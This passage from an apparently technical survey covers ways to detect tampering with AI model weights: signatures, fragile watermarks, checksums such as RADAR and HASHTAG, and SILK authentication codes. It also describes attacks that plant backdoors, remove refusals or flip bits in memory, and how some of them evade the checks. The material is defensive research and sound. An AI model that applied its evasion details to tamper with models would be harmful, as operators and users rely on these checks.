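Harmless changes also make the check fail. Correcting a typo in a signed description file does so, just as removing the model's refusals does. Each fine-tuned or quantised version also needs a new signature. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes linking each new signature to the previous one, so that users can trace a model's history. Users would still have to trust each signer's account of what had changed. Proofs that an update stayed within declared limits are intended to provide evidence of this.

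OMS does not stop the owner of a copy from skipping the signature check. Organisations that want the protection can also forget to use it, because the standard tools do not enforce their results. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early version of an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run software across groups of machines. The add-on checks a model's signature before the program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. It acts only on programs that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so if an administrator omits the label, the add-on does not check the model.

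## A hidden mark that breaks when weights change: DeepiSign-G

A signature sits in a separate file and is lost if someone copies only the weights, whereas a fragile watermark is hidden in the weights themselves. *DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a fragile watermark that should work on any kind of neural network. It extends the same group's *DeepiSign* (2021), which was specific to image classifiers. The publisher uses a secret key to hide a message in the model. Someone with the same key can later read the message back, and errors in it show that the weights have changed.

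### Hiding the message and reading it back

The program first puts all the model's weights in one list. It then uses random numbers derived from the key to assign them to blocks of up to 2,048, so that weights from the same part of the model are scattered across blocks. The number of weights in each block must be a power of two, so leftover weights go into smaller blocks.

Next, the program applies the Walsh-Hadamard transform to each block, turning its *n* weights into *n* new numbers called coefficients. Each coefficient combines all the weights in the block, adding some and subtracting others, and divides the result by √*n*. Applying the transform a second time restores the original weights.

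The program multiplies the coefficients by a power of ten and rounds them to whole numbers, keeping five significant figures. It hides the message in the four lowest binary digits of these numbers, where a change has the least effect. The key determines which coefficients and digits hold the message. In the experiments, about 1 percent of the coefficients held a message bit. The program then undoes the multiplication, applies the transform again and returns every weight to its original place. The marked model runs the same way as before, with slightly different weights.

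To check a model, the user's program repeats the shuffle and the transform with the same key and reads the hidden bits. The hidden message ends with a hash of the rest of the message, so the program recomputes that hash and compares the two. The user therefore doesn't need a separate copy of the message, which can include records such as the vendor's name and a hash of the training data. Because the stored hash covers only the message, the check doesn't detect a change to the weights unless it flips at least one hidden bit.

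### An example with four weights

Take a block of four weights: 0.12, −0.05, 0.31 and 0.08. Since √4 is 2, the coefficients are:

- *c_1* = (*w_1* + *w_2* + *w_3* + *w_4*) / 2 = 0.23
- *c_2* = (*w_1* − *w_2* + *w_3* − *w_4*) / 2 = 0.20
- *c_3* = (*w_1* + *w_2* − *w_3* − *w_4*) / 2 = −0.16
- *c_4* = (*w_1* − *w_2* − *w_3* + *w_4*) / 2 = −0.03

Multiplying by 100 gives 23, 20, −16 and −3. To hide a 1 in the lowest binary digit of the second number, the program changes 20 (10100 in binary) to 21 (10101), so *c_2* becomes 0.21. Transforming back gives weights of 0.125, −0.055, 0.315 and 0.075, each only 0.005 from its original value.

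Now suppose someone raises the second weight by 0.02. The coefficients *c_1* and *c_3* rise by 0.01, while *c_2* and *c_4* fall by 0.01. The second whole number is 20 again, so the hidden digit is 0 instead of 1. Changing any other weight by 0.02 would also have moved this number by one, to 20 or 22, and both end in 0 in binary. A single hidden bit can therefore reveal a change to any of the four weights.

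A much smaller change would go undetected. If the second weight rose by only 0.0004, *c_2* would fall by 0.0002, and the value before rounding would be 20.98, which still rounds to 21.

### The chance of missing a change

When 1 percent of the coefficients carry a bit, a block of 2,048 weights has about 20 hidden bits. If tampering scrambles them so that each is equally likely to be right or wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is (1/2)^20, about one in a million. Without the transform, a bit hidden in one weight could only help detect changes to that weight. Even a bit in every weight would miss about half of all single-weight changes, as Abuadbba and colleagues point out, because a scrambled bit is often right by chance.

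The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the change is large enough to scramble the bits. Changing one weight by δ moves each coefficient in its block by δ/√*n*, or about δ/45 in a block of 2,048 weights. In an example in the paper, the program multiplies the coefficients by ten million, so a lone weight has to change by more than about 0.000002 before any of the whole numbers change. Larger blocks would dilute each change further, which is one reason Abuadbba and colleagues limit the block size.

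The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the bits failing independently. When only one weight changes, every coefficient in the block moves up or down by the same amount, so the hidden bits tend to survive or fail together. For some changes, this makes the real chance of a miss far higher. Retraining changes many weights by different amounts, so its effect is much closer to random scrambling.

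### Five attacks on small classifiers

Abuadbba and colleagues tested the mark in five attack settings, three of which involved retraining. They measured the bit error ratio, the share of hidden bits that are read back incorrectly. The ratio is zero for an untouched model and about 50 percent for a fully scrambled message, since half the bits are still right by chance.

In one test, the researchers retrained VGG Face, a network that recognises 2,622 people, to label any photo containing a small square pattern as one particular person. In another, they retrained a text model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative to label negative reviews as positive when they contained an innocuous sentence about watching a 3D movie. They also retrained ResNet18, an image network, on traffic signs with the labels for "Stop" and "80 km/h" swapped.

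| Model | Accuracy before and after marking | Bit error ratio after one batch | Bit error ratio after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 77.84% both times | 48.90% | 49.72% |
| Film-review classifier | 84.47% both times | 28.24% | 49.58% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 98.60% both times | 40.56% | 50.37% |

Marking had no measurable effect on accuracy, and training on a single batch of examples broke the mark before the attacks had much effect. After that batch, VGG Face gave the attacker's chosen label to only 1.50 percent of the photos with the pattern, compared with 79.80 percent at the end, and ResNet18 did not yet confuse the two signs. The bit error ratio is a poor guide to how harmful a change is, because for VGG Face it was nearly the same for a failed attack as for a successful one.

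The other two tests changed weights directly. In one, setting to zero the 512 weights that lead to the "Stop" label in ResNet18's last layer produced a bit error ratio of 4.34 percent. This is close to the ratio expected if the hidden bits in every affected block were fully scrambled. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, or roughly 5,400 blocks, and the shuffle would spread the 512 weights over about 490 of them. Scrambling would make about half the hidden bits in those blocks wrong, giving a ratio of about 4.5 percent.

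The smallest change Abuadbba and colleagues tested was random noise added to 0.00001 percent of ResNet18's weights, or about one weight. The bit error ratio was 0.0099 percent, or about 11 wrong bits out of 110,000, and the check failed, as it should. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is very large compared with the network's weights, which are mostly small fractions. The test shows that the mark can catch a change to one weight, but not how small a change it can catch.

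All five tests simulate attackers who ignore the mark. Abuadbba and colleagues argue that nobody can find the right coefficients without the key, but they did not test an attacker who knows the method and tries to keep the message intact. Their program also chose the hiding places with the Mersenne Twister, a common random-number generator that was not designed for security. They note that a more sophisticated algorithm could replace it.

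### Whether a hidden mark improves on a signature

Abuadbba and colleagues consider digital signatures the straightforward solution, but they wanted an alternative because every model needs its own signature, which somebody has to distribute and store safely along with the model's records. If the signature is lost or altered, users can't easily tell whether the model is genuine, and protecting the signature may require extra infrastructure, such as certificate authorities. They regard this as a burden in places with weak security. A mark inside the model keeps the records and the check together.

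These are real drawbacks, but a signed hash detects every change to a file without altering the weights. If the signature is lost, the check fails, so the user gets a false alarm and can fetch another copy. The publisher can also put the model's records in an ordinary file and sign it with the rest. Fogel and colleagues built their checker to reject a release if a listed file is missing or an unlisted one is present, so nobody could remove the records undetected.

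DeepiSign-G also has a key-management problem, which is arguably worse. The same secret key hides the message and reads it, so anyone who can check a model can also alter it and add a valid mark. Signatures avoid this because users need only the public key to check a model. A publisher using DeepiSign-G would have to keep the key inside trusted devices or give each customer a separately marked copy with its own key, and neither is practical for a model that anyone can download.

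The hidden mark does have an advantage when people repackage a model. Moving the same 32-bit weights into another file format changes the file's hash but not the weights, so the program should still read the mark correctly if it lists the weights in the same order. A publisher could get much the same benefit by signing hashes of the weights instead of the files.

Reversible marks partly answer the objection that marking alters the weights. Guan, Feng and colleagues (2020) used one for integrity checks in *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) explains that a program can remove such a mark after reading it and recover the original weights perfectly.

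### Marks that locate and repair damage

A stronger reason to store check data in the weights is that it can help repair them. In their 2023 paper on self-checking weights, Gao and colleagues argue that an ordinary hash can neither locate tampering nor undo it. Hashing each layer separately narrows down the location, but repair still requires a clean copy, which an offline device may not have.

Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito (2021), in *NeuNAC*, proposed a fragile mark for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. According to Gao and colleagues, the mark can identify which block of weights changed, but it misses some changes and makes the model somewhat less accurate. They also describe a 2022 method by Zhao and colleagues that stores check data in the 12 lowest bits of each weight. It detected all the tampering in its tests and could restore part of the model's performance. The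 method uses self-embedding, a technique from image watermarking in which a picture contains a rough copy of itself.

Gao and colleagues took it down to single weights. A standard 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its order of magnitude and 23 for its digits. They treat the first 11 bits as the part worth protecting and use the last 20 for check data. A secret key arranges the weights of each layer in a ring, and the check data in each weight has two parts:

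- A mutual check combines the weight's own 11 important bits with those of the previous weight in the ring and with the key.
- A self-check of nine bits is computed from the rest of the same weight.

Because the combining operation, XOR, can be undone, the program can partly recover a damaged weight. It takes the mutual check from the next weight in the ring and removes the next weight's own bits and the key. This leaves the damaged weight's 11 important bits, which give its sign and approximate size. Gao and colleagues put the chance that an altered weight passes both checks at about one in a million.

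Repair fails when the next weight is damaged too. If tampering hits a random 20 percent of the weights, about a fifth of those can't be repaired, so around 4 percent of all the weights are lost. In tests that overwrote random weights in the first layer of four image classifiers, repair restored performance well until about 20 percent of the layer's weights had changed. The performance of LeNet, the smallest network, declined steadily and collapsed only when 90 percent had changed. *GHCW* (2025), a newer scheme, stores a compressed version of the model's most important information and tolerates tampering with up to 70 percent of the weights.

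Using 20 of every 32 bits lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, the deepest network tested, from 73.93 to 58.27 percent. Gao and colleagues then adjusted one more bit in each of a selection of weights, which raised accuracy to 74.01 percent. Because they kept the adjustments that improved accuracy on the test images, that figure is probably slightly too high.

For most people who run a downloaded model, fetching it again is simpler than self-repair and restores every weight exactly. Self-repair makes more sense for a device that has to keep working after random damage. It is less reassuring after a deliberate attack, because whoever changed the weights may also have had access to the key.

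### Quantisation and language models

Harmless quantisation breaks these marks, because it usually shifts weights by far more than is needed to scramble DeepiSign-G's message. A user who checked a 4-bit copy would therefore expect a bit error ratio near 50 percent, the same as after malicious retraining. Abuadbba and colleagues did not test quantisation. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues propose a semi-fragile mark in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, but it checks a model's outputs instead of its weights.

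Publishers could mark the quantised version instead, but it has less room for a mark. DeepiSign-G kept five significant figures from 32-bit weights, whereas the 16-bit formats common for language models hold only two or three. The self-checking method needs 20 bits of check data per weight, more than a 16-bit weight can hold. Qi and colleagues designed SILK for 4-bit weights, adding its checks during quantisation.

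There appears to be no published test of DeepiSign-G on a large language model. The survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests embedding hashes or signatures in a language model to detect tampering, but only as a possible use. Most work on marking language models has other aims. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) covers weight marks that must survive quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning so that owners can recognise their models. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fragile signal, but to detect edits to text that a model has written.

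The closest experiment is in *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which marked six language models with between 1 and 15 billion parameters so that device makers could block unauthorised models. *AttestLLM* describes its mark as robust, but a model passes only if every hidden bit in every layer checked is correct, so the mark behaves like a fragile one.

The check runs in a protected area of the device's processor. It feeds saved inputs into a layer, multiplies the output by a secret matrix and reads the hidden bits from the result. Checking every layer would be slow, so the program picks a few at random each round. If 4 of a model's 36 layers have changed and the program checks 4 per round, it has a 61 percent chance of missing all the changed layers in a given round. The chance that it misses them in ten straight rounds is about 0.7 percent. The checks slowed text generation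 by 8 to 9 percent on average.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 4 of the 32 layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and only those four failed the check. When they fine-tuned the whole model, every layer failed. Like the DeepiSign-G tests, these experiments did not include a small edit designed to remove refusals. Because the mark depends on how a layer responds to a limited set of saved inputs, a change that barely affects those responses could leave the mark intact.

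AttestLLM also shows how easily quantisation can cause a false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues marked a small Llama 3 model and then quantised it to 4 bits, 97.19 percent of the hidden bits were still correct, but one layer in eight failed the check. They restored every bit by adjusting the weights again after quantisation. A third-party distributor who quantised the model could not do this without the publisher's secrets.

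The mark alone does not catch an added LoRA adapter, so the device also has to watch the memory that holds the model and stop the program if anything there changes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system reports such changes accurately.

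## Checksums against bits flipped in memory: RADAR

AttestLLM relies on the operating system to report changes in memory, but a bit can change without any program writing to it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge. Heavy use of one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next, an effect called Rowhammer. Cosmic radiation and ageing hardware flip bits too. In all these cases the operating system has no write to report, and the file on disk still matches its signature.

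A single flipped bit can ruin a weight. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 32-bit weight of 0.002, which becomes about 6.8 × 10^35 if the top bit of its exponent flips. In the paper's tests on a small network that reads handwritten digits, about 48 percent of the parameters had at least one bit that, when flipped alone, cut accuracy by more than a tenth.

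Researchers have only recently shown that the memory on separate graphics cards has this weakness too. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. One flipped bit was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percent. The card's error correction was off during these tests. It stores extra bits alongside the data so that it can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended switching it on.

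In August 2026 the same team reported in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that error correction is not enough. With it switched off, they found 387 double-bit errors on four models of workstation card, which error correction could have detected but not repaired. They also found two triple-bit errors, which it could have missed. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average and gained full control of the host computer.

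The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* calls the result of a silent error "a wrong weight nobody will find". It also reports that the team found no flips in HBM, the type of memory in the largest data-centre GPUs. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, told its members not to treat error correction alone as a complete mitigation. Checking the weights while the model runs could find the wrong weight.

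### A two-bit signature for each group of weights

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that detects flipped bits in image classifiers with 8-bit weights. While the model is known to be intact, the program divides each layer's weights into groups, computes a two-bit signature for each group, and stores the signatures in the processor's on-chip memory. Each time the model runs, the program recomputes the signatures as the weights are loaded from main memory and compares them with the stored ones.

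An 8-bit weight is a whole number between −128 and 127. Flipping its top bit moves it up or down by 128, which is usually far more than the weight's size. When Li and colleagues ran the strongest attack then known, all 1,000 flips on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, hit a top bit, as did 913 of 1,000 on the larger ResNet-18. They therefore built the signature around that bit.

The program adds up the weights in a group to get a sum *M*, and derives two bits from it:

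*S_A* = floor(*M* / 256) mod 2

*S_B* = floor(*M* / 128) mod 2

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and "mod 2" gives 0 if that number is even and 1 if it is odd. One top-bit flip moves *M* by 128, which changes floor(*M* / 128) by one and therefore always changes *S_B*. Two flips in the same direction move *M* by 256, which changes *S_A* but not *S_B*. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the signature stays the same.

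Take a group of four weights: 12, −7, 30 and 5.

| State of the group | Numbers added | Sum *M* | Signature (*S_A*, *S_B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 12, −7, 30, 5 | 40 | 00 |
| Top bit of 12 flipped | −116, −7, 30, 5 | −88 | 11 |
| Top bit of −7 flipped as well | −116, 121, 30, 5 | 40 | 00 |

The program would detect the first flip alone, but the second one hides it. Each layer has a secret 16-bit key that determines which weights the program negates before adding them, which makes this hard to exploit. If the key negates the second weight, the intact group adds up to 12 + 7 + 30 + 5 = 54, with signature 00. After both flips, the sum is −116 − 121 + 30 + 5 = −202, with signature 10, so the program detects the change.

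Some pairs of flips still go undetected with this mask. If the signs are random, two flips in the same group cancel half the time, because the mask can also make a pair cancel that would otherwise have added up. But the attacker can no longer choose a pair that is sure to cancel.

Interleaving makes such pairs less common. The program fills each group with weights that are far apart in the layer, so nearby flips usually fall into different groups. The spacing can also be secret and differ between layers.

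The signature is much less sensitive to flips in the lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit moves *M* by 64, which changes *S_B* only about half the time, and flipping the lowest moves it by 1, which changes *S_B* about once in 128 times. Li and colleagues accept this because lower bits do less damage. On ResNet-20, about 30 flips of second-highest bits did as much damage as 10 flips of top bits. They suggest adding a third signature bit if the second-highest bit also needs protection.

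### Detection and repair on image classifiers

Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 69.79 to 0.18 percent. RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten on average. It then set every weight in the flagged groups to zero, which raised accuracy to between 60.69 and 66.33 percent, depending on group size. The paper's abstract gives a figure above 69 percent, but none of the detailed results after an attack is that high.

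Zeroing a group works because most weights are already close to zero, whereas a flipped top bit makes a small weight large. With smaller groups, fewer healthy weights are zeroed, but more signatures are needed. With 512 weights per group, ResNet-18 has about 23,000 groups, and their signatures take up 5.6 kilobytes. Accuracy then recovers to 60.69 percent. With 128 weights per group, it recovers to 66.33 percent, but the signatures need about four times the storage.

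A missed flip matters more for repair than for detection, because one flagged group is enough to detect an attack, but any missed flip continues to do damage. Li and colleagues simulated a layer of 512 weights in groups of 32, with ten random top-bit flips per round. RADAR failed to detect the attack in only about one in 100,000 rounds.

RADAR describes the extra running time as under 1 percent, which is true of ResNet-18 without interleaving (0.58 percent). With interleaving, which the better detection and repair results depend on, the extra time was 1.83 percent on ResNet-18 and 5.27 percent on ResNet-20. These times come from a simulated processor. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard code for detecting errors in data, took about five times as long as RADAR's check on ResNet-18 and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

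The comparison is exact, so intact weights never trigger an alarm. An accidental bit flip does trigger one, and the operator can't tell from the signature whether an attacker or a cosmic ray caused it. The operator needs a clean copy of the weights in either case.

Zeroing is no substitute for that copy. In *Crossfire*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) point out that zeroing cannot return the model to its original state and destroys healthy weights along with the damaged ones. Somebody still has to test how well the model works after a repair. This is a serious drawback for a model relied on to refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues measured only how well their classifiers recognised images, and a repair that preserves general ability could still remove safety-critical weights. Stopping the model and reloading it takes longer but avoids this problem.

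### What the signatures assume

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and knows that a checksum protects them, but does not know the secret key or the spacing. In tests where the attacker flipped ten more bits to hide the first ten flips, detection fell sharply without interleaving but stayed near its usual level with it. A 16-bit key has only 65,536 possible values, very few by cryptographic standards.

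The signatures and secrets must also be stored where the attacker cannot reach them. Li and colleagues put them in on-chip memory, which they assume is safe from bit flips, and assume that the core of the operating system is intact. Someone who controlled the operating system could replace the stored signatures or turn the check off. *GPUThor* shows that the same kind of fault that damages weights can also give an attacker control of the host computer that checks them, so this attack is a problem for RADAR as well as for error correction. Kummer and colleagues suggest keeping such secrets in a protected area of the processor, similar to the one AttestLLM uses.

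Finally, RADAR assumes that the attacker will flip only a few bits, since each one takes time and effort. Kummer and colleagues note that researchers have usually considered more than 25 flips difficult and 50 an upper limit. Those estimates may be too low, because Lin and colleagues produced roughly 100 to 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the strongest earlier GPU attack, depending on the card. More flips would make zeroing much more destructive, though they would not necessarily escape detection.

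### Checking fewer weights: HASHTAG and decoy neurons

Unlike RADAR, which reads every weight, *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) reads only the layers an attacker is most likely to choose. To find these layers, it estimates how much the model's error would change if a weight *p* switched sign. The estimate is proportional to (*p* · ∂*L*/∂*p*)², where *L* is the error on a small set of examples. It then averages the five highest values in each layer and ranks the layers by this average.

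The program then computes one 8-bit hash for each selected layer, using a table *T* that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. It combines the running hash with the next weight, looks up the result in the table, and continues to the end of the layer:

*h_i* = *T*[*h_(i−1)* XOR *x_i*]

If exactly one weight has changed, the final hash always differs. No two entries in the table are the same, so once two running values differ, they stay different as long as the remaining weights are the same. If several weights have changed, a later change has a 1 in 256 chance of undoing the effect of an earlier one. The program reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker cannot work out which changes would do this.

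HASHTAG detected all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers by checking at most five layers per model. AlexNet needed one layer, and MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers, needed five. HASHTAG raised no false alarms, and its hashes and tables took up at most 1.3 kilobytes. On ResNet-18 the check added about 0.01 percent to the running time, compared with 1.83 percent for RADAR, although the two figures come from different machines.

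These detection rates count an attack as caught if at least one of its flips landed in a checked layer. To catch every flip, Javaheripi and Koushanfar had to check seven layers of ResNet-18 and eight of ResNet-20. More importantly, the attacks in their tests flipped the most damaging bits without trying to avoid the checked layers, even though the threat model allows the attacker to know which layers those are. HASHTAG predicts well where an ordinary attack will strike, but these results give little assurance against an attack that deliberately avoids the checked layers. HASHTAG also ranks layers by damage to accuracy. A ranking based on damage to refusals might select different layers, and the disagreements between searches for safety-critical weights suggest that it would be less stable.

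Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, try to influence where the attacker strikes. They plant decoys, called honey neurons, which look like unusually good targets. The program multiplies a neuron's output by a factor γ and divides the weights that receive this output by γ. The model's answers stay the same, because

(*w* / γ) · (γ · *o*) = *w* · *o*.

But a change to one of the divided weights, or decoys, has γ times its normal effect. Suppose a neuron's output is 2, the next weight is 6 and γ is 3. The ordinary product is 6 × 2 = 12. The decoy version divides the weight by 3 and multiplies the output by 3, so its product is 2 × 6 = 12. If a flip adds 10 to the stored weight, the ordinary product rises to 32 but the decoy's rises to 72, so an attacker looking for the most damaging bits will tend to choose the decoys. The program runs a checksum over the decoy weights alone and restores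 any that change from a secure copy. Liu and colleagues report high detection rates and low-overhead recovery on various image models.

Decoys are canaries in the sense of *StackGuard* and have the same weakness, since damage elsewhere can leave them intact. Kummer and colleagues criticise NeuroPots because it does not detect changes in non-decoy neurons and so cannot confirm that a repaired model matches the original. They add that choosing decoys at random may select neurons that are rarely active.

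Crossfire combines decoys with hashes of whole layers. It also hashes rows and columns of weights, and finds an altered weight where a mismatched row and column meet. It sets many small weights to zero in advance, so that zeroing a damaged weight later often restores it exactly. The layer hashes can confirm that the restoration succeeded. Crossfire was tested on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and social networks. Over 2,160 experiments with up to 55 bit flips, it was 21.8 percent more likely than competing methods to restore the original model.

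Few operators appear to use any of these checks. Pranto and colleagues attribute this to the hardware or system software changes that the checks require. They instead propose training models to be less sensitive to bit flips, which left 20 to 50 percent fewer bits that could ruin a model if flipped alone. This training would reduce the number of weights to protect but would not reveal whether anyone had changed them.

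### Running RADAR on language models

Language models are much larger than the classifiers RADAR was made for, and they use their weights differently. Liu and Chen (*Rotated Robustness*, 2026) wrote a version of RADAR for language models and timed it on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. With RADAR, reading a prompt took 2.2 to 4.9 percent longer. Generating text took 130.8 percent longer on Mistral-Nemo, the largest model they timed, and 123 percent longer on Qwen2.5-7B.

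The difference arises because a model processes a whole prompt at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it reads. When it generates text one token at a time, it still reads every weight but does little arithmetic with each one, so computing the checksum becomes a large part of the total work. Serving more users at once would spread the checksum work over more tokens. The signatures for Qwen2.5-7B would need about 3 megabytes of secure storage, more than 500 times as much as those for ResNet-18.

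Liu and Chen also flipped a random 0.03 percent of the weight bits in four language models, 1,000 times each. They counted a model as broken if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. The intact 7-billion-parameter models scored about 5 to 6. Without protection, the models broke in at most 3.4 percent of the trials, but with RADAR they broke in every one. Each group of 512 weights contained more than one flipped bit on average, so RADAR zeroed groups throughout the model. Targeted attacks need far fewer flips, and the test provides little evidence of how well RADAR detects them, but it shows that the repair can do far more harm than the faults.

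Under targeted attacks, RADAR initially helped several of the eight models Liu and Chen tested, but all eight broke within 100 flips. They also considered an attacker who knows everything about the defence, including its secrets. With two coordinated changes, this attacker could reproduce a failure that one flip had caused in the unprotected model, without altering the signature. RADAR was not designed to withstand such an attacker, but the result shows that the method depends completely on secrecy. The cryptographic codes in SILK are meant to make changes that preserve the signature much harder to find.

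### Locating a fault and limiting its effect

When an alarm covers a whole language model, the operator has billions of weights to examine. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) developed a way to narrow the search. They flipped single, carefully chosen bits in two Llama models with 8-bit weights. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 61 to 3.2 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 69 to 3.9 percent in the 8-billion-parameter one.

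If a clean copy is available, the program runs both models on the same inputs and compares their activations after each layer. The activations match closely until the damaged layer, where they diverge sharply. The program then checks whether the damage is in the attention or the MLP part, hashes the weight matrices there, and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. For a model with 16 layers, this reduces the number of comparisons from about 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. Replacing the damaged matrix with the clean one fully restored accuracy in every test.

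When there is no clean copy, the program finds the damaged layer by making each layer's contribution slightly stronger, then slightly weaker, and measuring how the model's error changes. Strengthening an intact layer changes the error only a little, but the error jumps when the damaged layer is strengthened and falls when it is weakened. This method identified the right layer for all four faults tested in each model. Switching off that layer's contribution raised accuracy to 51 percent in the smaller model and 56 percent in the larger one.

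These faults were easy to locate because they all did severe damage. Liu and Chen mention earlier work in which a single flip planted a hidden backdoor. Such a fault, or one that affected only refusals, might hardly change the error on multiple-choice questions, so the search without a clean copy could miss it. Karamat and colleagues describe a similar gap in LM-Fix, another method for language models. LM-Fix feeds in a fixed test input and compares the final activations with a stored record, so it does not detect flips that have little effect on the activations for that input.

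Liu and Chen try to make each flip less harmful. A weight multiplies an activation *x*, so a flip that changes the weight by Δ changes the output by *x* · Δ. In most layers, a few positions have activations far larger than the rest. In one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model, one position reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so a flip in a weight attached to that position changed the output at least 30 times as much as the same flip would at most neighbouring positions. All three single-bit failures they examined in detail involved such positions.

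Their method spreads large activations over many positions by multiplying the activations *X* by a rotation matrix *Q* and the weights *W* by its inverse, *Q*ᵀ:

*XW* = (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*).

The product is the same, apart from small rounding errors when the program stores the rotated weights in 8 bits. Rotating the pair (6, 0), for example, gives about (4.24, 4.24). Repeating the step until the 6 is spread over 64 positions leaves 0.75 in each, so a flip attached to any one of them has an eighth of the effect it had before.

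Without protection, the eight language models broke after 2 to 18 targeted flips. With the rotation, six survived all 100 flips in the test, and the other two lasted 79 and 99. Reading a prompt took 5.2 to 14.1 percent longer, and generating text took 0.5 to 9.8 percent longer. But on the five largest models, QuaRot, an existing rotation designed to improve quantisation, did about as well. The extra planning in Liu and Chen's version therefore mainly helped the smallest models.

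The rotation protects only the large weight matrices, not the table that turns tokens into numbers, the normalisation weights or the quantisation scales. An error in one scale alters a whole group of weights. The rotation also resists tampering without giving any evidence that something has changed. Because it keeps the model's answers close to normal, it may make flips harder to detect by checking outputs alone. A signature computed from the stored weights would not have this problem, so an operator could use both, although the time taken by each would add up.

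## Authentication codes stored inside the weights: SILK

If a change scrambles a two-bit checksum like RADAR's, the result still has a one in four chance of matching the correct value. SILK, which Qi and colleagues first published in August 2026, makes such a match far less likely by storing a cryptographic check in the weights. The check builds on the message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute.

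Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, specify a standard way to make one:

*T* = *H*(*K_2* ‖ *H*(*K_1* ‖ *M*)).

Here *M* is the data, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *K_1* and *K_2* come from the same secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag *T* and compares it with the one supplied. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, as with DeepiSign-G's secret key, but this matters little when a chip checks its own memory.

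Encrypting the weights is no substitute for a MAC. *Tessera* (2026), a design for sending encrypted weights to small accelerators, has no MAC tags, so an attacker who can write to memory could flip bits in the encrypted data and corrupt the decrypted weights undetected.

### Large blocks and small blocks

A designer must decide how much data each tag covers. A 128-bit tag for every 64 bytes adds 25 percent to storage and memory traffic, or about 1 gigabyte for an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights. One tag for every 8 kibibytes (KiB) adds only 0.2 percent, or about 8 megabytes. But the chip cannot check that tag until the whole block has arrived, so it must either buffer the data or start computing with unverified weights. *SeDA* (2025) includes an extreme case, a single code for all the weights, which can be checked only after the model has finished running.

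SILK checks the weights in small units and stores each unit's authentication code in the low-order bits of the weights themselves. It protects the path from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which a check at loading does not cover. To show why this path matters, Qi and colleagues changed one byte of a speaker-verification model after it had passed its loading check. The model then accepted a borderline impostor, although its overall error rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

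### Fitting the check into 4-bit weights

An earlier version of SILK replaced the lowest bit of every weight with a check bit. Each check bit depended on the key, the rest of the weight, its position and 16 of the preceding 64 bytes. Changing one byte typically affected 17 checks, so the change had a 2^−17 chance, or one in 131,072, of passing them all. In 8 million simulated attempts, 54 changes passed, close to the expected 61.

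Storing the codes in 8-bit weights raised the perplexity of eight language models by at most 0.17. A 4-bit weight has far fewer bits to spare, and replacing one bit in each weight raised TinyLlama's perplexity from 9.09 to 99.4. Further training brought it down only to 10.5. Using fewer check bits restored the model's quality but weakened the protection.

The version from November 2026 needs only 36 check bits for each unit of weights and adds them during quantisation. It works with GPTQ, a common method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to offset the error. SILK looks for low-order bits that it can flip with little loss of accuracy, and GPTQ then adjusts later weights to compensate for the flips.

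Suppose two weights, 3.2 and 4.9, multiply the same input *x* and together contribute 8.1*x*. Ordinary GPTQ rounds the first to 3, adds the missing 0.2 to the second and rounds the resulting 5.1 to 5, for a total of 8*x*. If the check requires the first weight to end in 0 instead of 1, the program stores 2 (binary 010) instead of 3 (011). It then adds the missing 1.2 to the second weight and rounds the resulting 6.1 to 6, so the total is still 8*x*. Without that adjustment, the total would be 7*x*. In practice, different weights rarely receive identical inputs, so the compensation is usually only partial.

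On TinyLlama with 4-bit weights, putting the check in predetermined bits raised perplexity by 29.5 percent on average. Choosing which bits to use reduced the increase to 0.45 percent, and GPTQ's compensation reduced it to 0.07 percent. Across the 4-bit models and keys that Qi and colleagues tested, perplexity rose by less than 1 percent, and accuracy on six standard tasks changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. With 8-bit weights, perplexity rose by at most 0.02 percent.

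### Checking weights as they arrive

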